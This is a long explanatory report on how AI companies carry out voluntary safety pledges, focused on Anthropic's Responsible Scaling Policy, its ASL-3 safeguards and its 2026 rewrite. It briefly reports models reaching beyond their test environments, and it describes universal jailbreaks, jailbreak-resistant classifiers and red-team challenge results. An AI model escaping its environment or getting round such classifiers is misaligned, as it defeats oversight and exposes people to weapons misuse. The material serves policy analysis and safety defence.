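# How AI companies carry out their voluntary safety pledges, and whether it makes a difference

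## What the companies promised, and what carrying out a promise involves

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have made public safety pledges, or voluntary commitments, that no law required. Some cover testing models before release, and others cover protecting models against theft. The latest cover who checks a company's safety work and who hears the results. Governments brokered the best-known pledges, and several companies have written more into their own policies. Most pledges apply to frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the limit of what the field can build.

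Signing a pledge changes little unless the company follows through. Follow-through here means everything a company does to carry out a pledge after announcing it.

### The pledges of 2023, 2024 and 2026

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

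The signatories agreed to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), and to work towards sharing information about risks with each other and with governments. They agreed to protect model weights, the trained parameters that make up a model, and to reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities. The other four commitments, which concern public trust, are to develop ways to recognise AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on what models can and cannot do, research harms such as bias and loss of privacy, and use AI on problems such as cancer detection and climate change.

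This text exists in two versions that differ in scope. In the July version, which OpenAI published on its website, the commitments that mention particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. In the September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, they applied to any model more powerful than the company's own best. If a company's next model was less powerful than GPT-4, these commitments therefore did not cover it under the July wording, but might have under the September wording. The companies promised to test their models but did not explain how the results would affect decisions about whether to release a model, as Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* in 2023.

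The next round of pledges came at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, when sixteen organisations agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in full. The sixteen were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. They reaffirmed most of the 2023 practices. Each also promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, explain how it would stay below them, and in the extreme case decline to develop or deploy a model that it could not make safe enough. Before the next summit, in France in February 2025, each would publish a safety framework showing how it had done this.

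A safety framework is a company's published policy on which AI capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do about them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, before Seoul, and Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. Most frameworks centre on if-then commitments, which are pledges to apply stated safeguards if a model reaches a stated capability. For instance, OpenAI's framework has a "High" threshold for models that could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI pledges not to deploy a model that reaches this threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

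The Seoul deadline seems to have led some companies that had no such document to publish one. METR examined three frameworks in its first comparison, in August 2024. It counted twelve in the March 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and again in December 2025. By then four more companies had joined the original sixteen, so eight of the twenty signatories had not delivered what they promised. METR's running index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six of them as having published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two were IBM, which had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The number of frameworks rose around the deadline and then stopped rising, which fits the idea that the deadline prompted companies that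 were willing to publish but did not influence the rest.

A company can also publish a framework without the promised contents. METR compared twelve frameworks in December 2025 and found capability thresholds in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. It found no halting conditions in those of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI. The Seoul text allows a company to define its thresholds by capability, by estimates of risk or by the setting in which people use a model, so it is hard to call any particular framework a breach.

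The most recent pledge is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine linked the pledge's language on hacking to a series of disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond their test environments.

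The Joint Commitment consists of four layers, which Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* gives close to the original wording:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats and to models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes what it finds.
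3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above and sees that the company deals with the problems.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* observed that the signatories named no common auditor or single testing method. They agreed to meet regularly and work out standards. They also said it might make sense over time to turn the steps into law, according to a clause quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The White House announced dates two months later, after a meeting with the signatories on 3 December. Each company would form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have the board committee review compliance by the January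 date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Over three years, the pledges have moved from what a company should do to its models towards how it should organise itself. The 2023 text makes no one responsible for carrying it out, sets no deadline and includes no penalty. The Seoul text sets one firm deadline, for publishing a framework, and has a paragraph on assigning roles and resources. The Joint Commitment is mostly about roles, and lets each company decide what its controls should be.

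### From promise to consequence

Turning a signed pledge into a safer model involves six tasks. Someone has to define the pledge's terms, assign responsibility for it, start and fund the work, record progress, report it, and set a consequence for failure. A company can fail at any of these while appearing to do the others.

The 2023 pledge to protect model weights makes a good test case because its purpose is clear. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model where the developer's safeguards do not apply. Signatories agreed to limit access to staff whose jobs require it, set up a "robust" programme for detecting insider threats, and keep the weights in an "appropriately secure environment". Little is public about how any signatory put this pledge into practice, so what follows pairs the public record with an invented company, Company A, whose figures are also invented. On the day it signs,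 250 of Company A's 900 staff can copy the weights of its best unreleased model.

Engineers can't make a model "appropriately secure" until the company decides which attackers it needs to stop. The safety frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 set different standards. xAI described its standards as sufficient to stop a motivated non-state actor. Microsoft aimed to protect models it rates high-risk against insiders and most cybercrime groups. Anthropic's policy at the time also covered state-sponsored programmes, provided they relied on broad, untargeted techniques. For its most dangerous category, Meta promised as much protection as was technically feasible and "commercially practicable", so its standard depends partly on cost. These frameworks were written to meet a later pledge than the 2023 one, but the underlying promise is the same. A thief who would fail at one company might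 well succeed at another, even if both kept that promise.

It is unclear which models the September 2023 text covers. It applies to models more powerful than a company's "current" best, and "current" could refer to the day the company signed or to any later day.

Wang and colleagues had this problem when they scored the signatories. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, three of them on weights, and two researchers independently judged every company on every indicator. The two agreed on 363 of 480 judgements (about three in four), and the team attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording. These researchers were outsiders with nothing to gain from either reading, whereas staff with a product to ship have a reason to prefer the easier one. Unless somebody writes an interpretation down, each department can keep believing that it complies. Suppose Company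 A writes down that at most 40 people may copy the weights, that every copy sets off an alert, and that a hired team tries to steal the weights once a year.

Someone has to be responsible for meeting that target. Company A assigns it to the head of security, which may be a mistake because research managers control the access list. They prefer a long list, since experiments go faster when nobody has to ask permission. Someone who is responsible for a result but lacks the authority to order it can only ask others to cooperate. The 2023 text does not cover who should be responsible. At Seoul, the signatories did agree to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources". The Joint Commitment's internal team and board committee are a more specific version of the same idea, though a named team can still lack authority.

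The next step is to set up a work stream, a continuing piece of work with an owner, staff and a target, to meet the pledge. A work stream for protecting weights might involve measures like those in companies' frameworks, such as encrypted weights at Microsoft, hardware security tokens for engineers at Amazon, and hired attackers who test the defences at Anthropic. At Company A, six engineers need nine months to build storage that lets researchers run a model without being able to copy it. The obvious danger is that the company moves the engineers to a product launch in month three. A less obvious danger is that the company relabels existing work as work done for the pledge. Amazon's framework describes some of its measures as elements of its "existing security approach". Existing measures can be just as good as new ones, but if a company can satisfy a pledge with last year's practices, the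 pledge has not led to any new work.

The company then has to record its progress in a way that somebody could check. Company A needs the starting figure of 250, the target of 40 and a date. Without the starting figure, nobody can later show that anything improved. Organisations also tend to count what is easy to count. Company A might record that 95% of staff have completed a course on insider threats, even though its access list is as long as before. Or it might report that 40 people have permanent access and leave out another 90 whose temporary access never lapsed.

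Who sees the record is a separate decision, and a detailed public account of weight security would help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that apart from the commitment on public reporting, the signatories never promised to publish evidence of what they had done. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on weight security in their study, but a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company with that score could still have excellent security. Disclosing nothing is harder to defend, because for each of the three weight indicators at least one company had disclosed enough to earn the point. The Seoul signatories agreed to be publicly transparent except where that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit, and to give governments more detail. Under the Joint Commitment, the reports go up to the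 board committee, and none of the four layers includes publication.

Finally, the company must decide what happens if it misses its target. When Company A's deadline arrives, 130 people can still copy the weights. Management could hold back the next model until the number falls, cut somebody's bonus, or tell the public. It could also release the model on schedule and revise the target to "access limited where practicable", but then staff will learn that they needn't take the next target seriously.

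The actual pledges include few consequences for companies that break them. The White House attached no penalty to the 2023 commitments. Under the Seoul text, a company that cannot bring a model's risks below its threshold is to stop, which is a severe consequence, but the company itself sets the threshold and assesses the risk. The signatories also reserved the right to change their approaches as the science develops, provided that they explain the changes publicly. Tom's Hardware noted that the Joint Commitment left open how and when companies would remedy breaches. The December dates, as CNA reported them, carry no penalty either.

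An earlier episode suggests what can happen when nobody settles this beforehand. At the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, four leading developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access. When the magazine asked the responsible British ministry whether voluntary pledges were enough, given this, the ministry replied that the agreements reached in Seoul, which were a further set of pledges, "speak for themselves".

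### Activity, compliance and effect

Disputes about whether pledges work often confuse activity, compliance and effect, which do not always occur together. Activity is the work a company does in a pledge's name, such as holding meetings, hiring staff or setting up a new storage system. Compliance is doing what the pledge says. Effect is a reduction in risk that would not have happened without the pledge.

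A company can comply with a pledge without doing anything. In the study by Wang and colleagues, fourteen of the sixteen companies earned full marks on the commitment to make AI-generated audio and images recognisable, in many cases because they made no audio or image models. Compliance also doesn't show that a pledge changed what a company does. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, as promised, but the researchers point out that the market rewards such reporting anyway.

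Weights are a harder case of the same kind. The 2023 text describes them as "core intellectual property", and a company that has spent a fortune training a model has a strong commercial reason to keep rivals from copying it. Suppose Company A had met its target of 40. Crediting the pledge would require knowing how many people would have had access if the company had never signed, and that number might also be 40. It would also require knowing whether the shorter list made theft less likely. A shorter list would reduce the risk from a disgruntled employee, but it might hardly reduce the risk from an intelligence service that gets in through a supplier. Showing that a pledge lowered risk therefore takes separate evidence that the pledge led to the work and that the work lowered the risk.

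A company can also break a promise and still do good. Company A had 130 people on the list after promising 40. But if the list would have stayed at 250 without the pledge, this broken promise did more good than many kept ones, which a scorecard of promises kept and broken would not show.

Wang and colleagues recommended that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to show whether they were acting differently from how they would have acted without it. The White House did not include such a report in the 2023 pledge. The comparison is difficult even for people inside a company, because they can't observe what it would have done if it hadn't signed.

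There are three competing views of whether pledges make a difference. The first is that they drive safety work inside companies, because a public target gives the people responsible for safety a deadline and a reason to ask for staff and money. The second is that companies keep the pledges that are easy to carry out and miss, delay or rewrite those that become too burdensome. The third is that pledges matter only once the law backs them, because only then can somebody outside the company demand evidence and punish a failure.

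## The case that public pledges drive safety work inside a company

Holden Karnofsky, who has worked on safety frameworks both outside and inside a company, gives the fullest account of the first view. In 2023 he helped METR develop the idea behind these frameworks. He later advised Anthropic on its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), joined the company full-time in January 2025, and led the RSP rewrite that Anthropic published in February 2026. He is married to Anthropic's president, as he pointed out in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a 2025 podcast interview.

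### What the policies were for

Karnofsky had three aims for policies of this kind, and only the first concerns a pledge's effect inside the company that makes it. He wanted the policies to act as forcing functions, public targets that make people inside a company do work they would otherwise postpone. He also wanted companies to try out practices that governments could later require, since lawmakers are more willing to require what somebody already does. Finally, he hoped companies and governments would come to agree on which risks were serious and how to test for them.

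He says he never expected the policies to make one company stop development while its rivals carried on, though many people read them that way. METR's original proposal included an escape clause that a company could use if less careful rivals were pushing ahead, provided it was open about doing so. In his view, a pledge can work without being unbreakable, because a company that has told the world what safety requires will find it embarrassing to fall short and will try to avoid that.

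In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky compared AI pledges to campaigns for better treatment of farm animals, which he used to help fund. Activists pressed grocers and fast-food companies to promise to buy only cage-free eggs, and he estimated that companies had kept about half of the pledges, perhaps more. He counts this as a great success, because he wants pledges to improve a bad situation and doesn't expect them to fix it. The comparison is a little generous to AI companies, because campaigners can find out fairly easily what eggs a grocer sells, and they went back to protest when companies broke their word.

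### How a public goal changes a decision

When a company breaks a pledge, the embarrassment is shared by everyone who works there, so each person feels little of it. But whether the company keeps the pledge depends on decisions by particular people who have other work to do. Karnofsky's explanation is that the risk of embarrassment affects those decisions through common knowledge, meaning that everyone in the company knows the goal, knows that its leaders support it, and knows that everyone else knows this too.

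Suppose a product manager wants to switch off a safety filter because it annoys a large customer. If only the safety team has backed the filter, a safety researcher has to persuade the manager to keep it, and a manager with a sales target can refuse. But if the company's leaders have publicly declared the goal that the filter serves, the manager has to explain why the company should miss it. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the researcher can go to someone more senior who also knows about the goal.

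Karnofsky thinks most of the RSP's force came from this friction and the possibility of escalation, and less from the formal threat that Anthropic might have to stop training models. He argues that staff already have a strong incentive to meet a goal if missing it would embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and show up in performance reviews.

A public goal also helps teams get the resources they need. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that immediately after Anthropic adopted the RSP, its security team said it could not meet the requirements without more staff, and got them. Anthropic reported that by May 2024, about 8% of its employees worked on security or related areas. The timing fits his explanation, although a fast-growing company with valuable secrets would have hired some of these people anyway.

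### The ASL-3 protections against misuse

His main example is a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. One half protects model weights from theft. The other half, the deployment standard, is meant to stop people from using Anthropic's models to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic had to have the ASL-3 safeguards in place to deploy any model that could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use such a weapon, or any model for which it could not rule this out. It activated the safeguards in May 2025.

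The deployment standard called for models "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" them. The main obstacle was jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that get a model to give answers its developer trained it to refuse. Anthropic worried most about universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any question within a subject, because it expected a novice to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. When the company made its pledge, universal jailbreaks were widely available and almost anyone could use them, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025).

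Anthropic decided that "robust" meant identifying the most likely routes to a weapon and putting significant obstacles in them. It did not try to block every route or to withhold single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula of sarin.

Anthropic's main defense against jailbreaks is a set of Constitutional Classifiers, separate language models that check what a user types and what the main model writes, and block dangerous material in real time. Karnofsky says researchers prioritized them largely because the RSP created pressure to resist jailbreaks. Anthropic also added slower, more powerful monitoring that runs after the fact, offered rewards of up to $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak, and used contractors to watch black markets for jailbreaks and stolen login credentials.

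Researchers invented the classifiers, but much of the company had to cooperate to put them to use. Engineers had to build them into the production systems and adjust those systems as the classifiers changed. Somebody had to make the classifiers run cheaply and smoothly without weakening them. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions the classifiers blocked, and decide which customers to exempt, such as legitimate researchers. The company also had to work with partners that offer its models on their own platforms, so that the same classifiers and rules applied there.

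This work could easily have stalled. The tasks fell to departments with different managers and priorities, and many of the people involved had their own opinions about what was dangerous. For some of them, the classifiers had only drawbacks. The people who run a production system want it to be fast and reliable, and checking every exchange with a second model helps with neither. The staff who handle complaints hear from biologists who couldn't get an answer, but don't find out when a would-be poisoner gives up.

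Any one department could therefore have had a good reason to put the work off. But the protection depends on all of them, since a user blocked by a classifier on Anthropic's own website can go to a partner's platform if no classifier runs there. Karnofsky thinks that without a shared goal, some teams would have prioritized the work and others would not, leaving the protection weak. He believes Anthropic would not have reached its current resistance to jailbreaks without something very much like the RSP.

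Anthropic's test results suggest that the protection was substantial, though the competing demands may have weakened it. In a public challenge, 339 people got past an early version of the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Only four of them got answers to all eight, taking an estimated 50 hours on average. Anthropic then deployed smaller classifiers, intended to raise fewer false alarms, and acknowledged that they might be easier to defeat.

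Later tests were more encouraging. The version that Anthropic was preparing to release blocked 98.3% of a collection of earlier attacks, compared with 93.1% for a predecessor that had withstood thousands of hours of testing. In a separate experiment, the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53% after the company retrained a classifier on variations of known jailbreaks, but the false alarm rate on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Every improvement of this sort creates work for the people who deal with customers, so the company needed their cooperation for as long as it kept improving the classifiers.

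### Having to explain it in writing

The RSP also required Anthropic to write down why it thought its safeguards met the standard. Karnofsky, who worked on the resulting safeguards report, found the exercise useful in itself. The writers had to collect information from many parts of the company, and having it in one place made it much easier to see where the biggest weaknesses were and which claims the rest of the argument depended on.

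Some of those weaknesses appear in the published version. Anthropic acknowledged that it offered less protection against people who needed only a little help, and against types of weapon it had not focused on. It also explained how much its argument depended on finding and fixing new jailbreaks quickly. The company expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on no more than one day in five to ten. This was only a forecast, but it is much easier to check than a promise to be "robust".

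The report kept affecting decisions after Anthropic published it. The company had committed to reassess its safeguards at least once a year, and to investigate any change that materially weakened its argument and correct the problem within 30 days. When staff later considered exempting a customer or altering a classifier, Karnofsky often heard someone point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. They could still make the change, but only loosening the safeguards would require an awkward explanation. This bias toward tighter safeguards is useful in a company that receives many requests for exemptions, each of which may look harmless alone.

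The strength of the bias must depend on who will read the explanation. Anthropic removed sensitive material from the public version and shared none of its documentation about partner platforms, citing confidentiality. If the company loosened its safeguards on a partner's platform, it might have to justify the change only to its own staff and board. Even so, Anthropic (2026) judged the exercise valuable enough to repeat regularly as a series of Risk Reports.

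### Three tests of a good target

Karnofsky came to think that a forcing function works well only if its target is ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial. This means that the target requires work the company would not otherwise do, is within reach of the people who have to meet it, and is likely to remain a good use of their time even if the company is wrong about some of the risks.

The target of resisting jailbreaks passes the first two tests. Universal jailbreaks were easy to find when Anthropic set out to make them rare, and it largely succeeded. Karnofsky is less confident about the third test, because he isn't sure the result justified the effort and wonders whether moderate protection on many subjects would have been better than strong protection on a few.

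Karnofsky has similar doubts about the other half of ASL-3, which covers security. Staff disagreed about what that half meant. The company put much of its effort into limiting how fast data can leave its network, which makes stealing files as large as model weights slow. Karnofsky considers that a reasonable bet, but worries that it drew too much attention away from duller, more general security improvements.

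Karnofsky's example of a bad target is the next level up. Staff generally understood the old RSP to require protection against state-backed thieves once models reached certain further capabilities, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach them within two years. The target was ambitious, but Karnofsky saw no way to meet it in time without either pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which has described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Karnofsky also thought the target failed the third test, because he expected rivals to carry on if Anthropic slowed down.

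He reports that the urgency of the ASL-3 work disappeared. Staff could gamble on long shots or make small improvements and hope the deadline was far off. More worryingly, everyone knew that declaring a model over the threshold could do the company great damage, and he felt enormous pressure to find that models were still below it. He doesn't believe Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements. But if he is right about the pressure, an unachievable target can be worse than none, because it gives a company a reason to underestimate how dangerous its models are.

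A problem with the test of achievability is that its result depends on what a company is willing to sacrifice. Karnofsky says that Anthropic could not protect its weights against a state in the time available while continuing to develop models at its present speed, not that it could never do so. A company that applies his tests therefore has to decide how much speed it would give up for safety before it can say which targets are achievable. If it would give up very little, it will choose easy targets. The requirement of ambition should prevent this, but people outside the company are poorly placed to judge how hard a target was.

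Anthropic also chose the jailbreak target without using these tests. It asked which safeguards would keep the risk low, and only later discovered that the target was achievable. If the company had asked its engineers in 2023 what they were confident of achieving, they might have proposed an easier target.

### How much weight the testimony can bear

The argument rests largely on one insider's account of one company. Karnofsky has personal ties to Anthropic, and he credits the features of the RSP that he kept and criticizes the ones he removed. But he also volunteers that the policy's best-known success may not have been worth the effort, and that he had himself overemphasized protecting weights. Someone who simply wanted to advertise the policy would be unlikely to admit either. Anthropic also concluded that the RSP had led it to develop stronger safeguards, but it was assessing its own policy,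 and Karnofsky led the work on the revision it was announcing.

A bigger problem is that nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without an RSP, and other developers are only a rough comparison. Anthropic notes that some of them have introduced similar classifiers against biological weapons, and counts this among the ways its policy encouraged others. But it could equally be a sign that Anthropic would have built classifiers anyway, as models became more capable and the danger more obvious. The evidence is not enough to tell which is right, because several of the other developers had also made if-then commitments.

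It is also unclear how much danger the classifiers prevented. In early 2026, nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that its models posed a high risk of helping novices make weapons, even after supporting a large laboratory trial. Although the company had good reasons not to wait for proof, the example is much better evidence that a pledge can lead to safety work than that the work made anyone safer.

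Accounts of OpenAI's Superalignment team weaken the argument. In 2023 OpenAI publicly promised 20% of its computing power to the team, which worked on controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. About six people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that the company never kept this promise. They said its leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though the team's total use never came close to 20%. These sources were anonymous, but Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said publicly when he resigned that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute" (Wccftech).

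This pledge had much of what Karnofsky's mechanism requires. It was public and came from the company, and the people who depended on it knew about it. It also seems to pass at least two of his three tests, since 20% was a large share and the company controlled its own chips. The pledge may have failed because it was too vague to enforce. A source cited by Quartz said that OpenAI never made clear whether it meant 20% in each of four years or 5% a year for four years. But the team reportedly received too little computing power for the difference to matter much.

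Karnofsky's mechanism requires leaders to support the goal, and he could reply that OpenAI's leaders did not really support it. That may well be true, but the theory would be hard to test if the only sign of genuine support were that the company kept its promise.

The quality of the staff may matter more than the wording of the pledge. Karnofsky accepts that most of the impact of these policies depends on having people in the company who take them seriously, and he expects little from a company that made a pledge only to look good. Anthropic attracts people who take them seriously. Leike joined it after leaving OpenAI, as did John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, according to Fortune (2024). The same article reported that OpenAI's staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch. If that is right, the launch date limited how much safety work they could do, whereas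 the ASL-3 standard was supposed to delay a launch until the safety work was done.

The two companies' pledges also differed in whether neglecting safety work could delay a product. Anthropic had ruled out deploying a model over the threshold without ASL-3 safeguards, so neglecting the classifiers risked delaying a release, and the people keenest to release the model had a reason to help. OpenAI could turn down the Superalignment team's requests without delaying any product. Karnofsky may be right that embarrassment and friction were the main things driving the work at Anthropic, but ASL-3 also had a condition on deployment, and one case is not enough to separate their effects.

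In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to delay development and deployment as needed to meet its safety targets, and began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals it describes as nonbinding. If Karnofsky is right, staff should pursue those goals about as hard as they pursued ASL-3, or harder, since the goals are more specific and realistic. He is fairly optimistic that this will happen but regards the question as open.

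## The case that pledges give way when keeping them is costly

Critics of voluntary pledges saw Anthropic's decision as the outcome they had predicted. They can accept that the RSP led to real work on ASL-3 and still argue that a company keeps a pledge only until doing so requires too great a sacrifice. On this view, pledges that would one day require a large sacrifice are the most likely to fail.

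### How a company can escape its own promise

The argument starts from how much control a company keeps over its pledge after making it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, for example, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy, decides how to interpret it. That officer and the chief executive decide whether the company's assessment of a model's risks is adequate and whether to go ahead with the model. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

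Someone has to do each of these jobs, and a voluntary policy probably has to leave most of them to the company. But together they give a company under pressure several ways to avoid keeping a pledge without openly breaking it. It can interpret a vague term in its own favor, find that a model falls just short of a threshold, decide that imperfect safeguards are good enough, or, if none of that works, change the policy.

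The more a company would lose by keeping its promise, the more likely it is to take one of these ways out. Suppose a developer has promised to hold back its next model until the safeguards pass a test. If fixing the safeguards takes a week, the developer will probably wait, because a week of lost sales would hurt it less than a scandal over breaking the promise. If the fix takes a year, the lost sales are about fifty times larger, and rivals may win the customers for good. The scandal might also be worse, since the model is presumably more dangerous, but there is no reason to expect it to be fifty times worse.

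If this is right, a company's record of keeping inexpensive promises is weak evidence of whether it will keep an expensive one. That weakens the best evidence for the first view, Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards. The company reported that it had put them in place alone and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". A test of the critics' view has to use promises that threatened to cost much more.

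### What Anthropic had promised

From the beginning, Anthropic presented the RSP as a policy that could require it to stop training models. Its 2023 explanation of the policy, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, said that the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outgrew its safety procedures. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, said that Anthropic had publicly committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

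Version 2.2 also required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. Tests for dangerous capabilities seldom give a clear answer, so a company could have to meet all of a threshold's requirements without ever being sure that its model was dangerous.

The promise was never unconditional, though. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the AI governance research organisation GovAI traced the history of an escape clause. In the original policy, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, in October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if a rival had passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have had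 to make a significant effort to persuade the US government to regulate. The clause was in a footnote, and many readers seem to have missed it or thought it unimportant.

### Changes before the rewrite

Anthropic adjusted the policy several times before it dropped the promise to pause. In October 2024, it acknowledged in its public log of changes that it had finished a round of tests three days late and had run tests in one area that were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for. In the new version of the policy, Anthropic allowed six months between rounds of testing instead of three and noted that current methods could not measure the margin with confidence. The company concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of whether it complied with them.

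A commenter on that version, quoted in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, had a more serious complaint. Anthropic had replaced one trigger for ASL-3, the ability to self-replicate, with the ability to carry out AI research, which the commenter considered much more dangerous. If so, a model could now become more dangerous before triggering the stronger safeguards.

In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic also narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security had to guard against. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the amendment extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Staff had disagreed about whether they were supposed to stop such people from stealing model weights, and the company chose the less demanding interpretation.

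Anthropic committed in 2023 to writing the measures for the next level, ASL-4, before it reached ASL-3. When it activated ASL-3, the policy in force described ASL-4 security only as protection against theft by states and left further details to a future update. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards.

None of this shows that Anthropic acted in bad faith. It disclosed the changes itself, a delay of three days is trivial, and less frequent tests may be better tests. It also tightened the policy in places, such as by adding a threshold in March 2025 for models that could help state weapons programmes. But in several cases where the company's practice differed from its rules, it changed the rules, and it put off the definitions that were likely to be most expensive to meet.

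The decisions about thresholds are harder to interpret. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of its thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It admitted that ruling out this ability was becoming difficult and involved judgments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later Anthropic removed the threshold in its new RSP.

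This looks like a company escaping a limit as it got close, although crossing that threshold would have required little more of the company. Anthropic would have needed ASL-3 security, which it already had, and a written case that it had reduced the risks from models pursuing goals of their own. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 anyway. It had also earlier activated the ASL-3 safeguards against weapons when it was unsure whether a model needed them.

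The expensive requirements applied at the higher thresholds, where models could dramatically speed up AI research or substantially help a state's weapons programme. Karnofsky had these thresholds in mind when he described the pressure to find that models were still below them. Anthropic's admission in February makes his worry more credible, because the judgments were becoming subjective just as the stakes were about to rise. The admission doesn't show that the pressure had changed any decision.

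### What Anthropic changed, and why

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separated what the company would do regardless of what its rivals did from what it thought the whole industry should do. Many of the most demanding safeguards moved into the second group and became recommendations. The table compares the old policy with the new one, using the wording of version 3.4 where Anthropic has since revised the details.

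| Situation | Before February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic can't make a highly capable model safe enough | Don't train or deploy it, unless the escape clause applies | Delay if Anthropic has a significant lead; at least match rivals' safeguards if those are strong; otherwise the company decides |
| A model could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons | Apply the ASL-3 safeguards | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 safeguards |
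| A model could do the job of an entry-level AI researcher | Apply ASL-3 security and write a case that the risks are acceptable | No separate requirement |
| A model could dramatically speed up AI research | Protect the weights against theft by states, at a minimum | Pursue research into stronger security, monitor AI development closely and publish the results; protection against states is a recommendation for the industry |

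Anthropic's main reason was that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It wrote that if it stopped to build safeguards while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. It acknowledged that this situation had not arisen yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

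The company had hoped that its thresholds would help with this problem, because evidence that a model had crossed one would persuade governments and other companies to act too. But the evidence was ambiguous. In biology, for example, Anthropic's models passed most of its quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. Those results were not enough to show that the risk was high either, and by the time a longer study was finished, more powerful models were available. The US government, meanwhile, had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Anthropic expected that if it paused on such evidence, other companies would not slow down with it.

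Karnofsky's point about pressure on threshold decisions was another reason for the change, since removing the obligation to stop should make it easier to be honest about a model's dangers. Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Loose definitions would also have been harder for outsiders to notice than the removal of the obligation.

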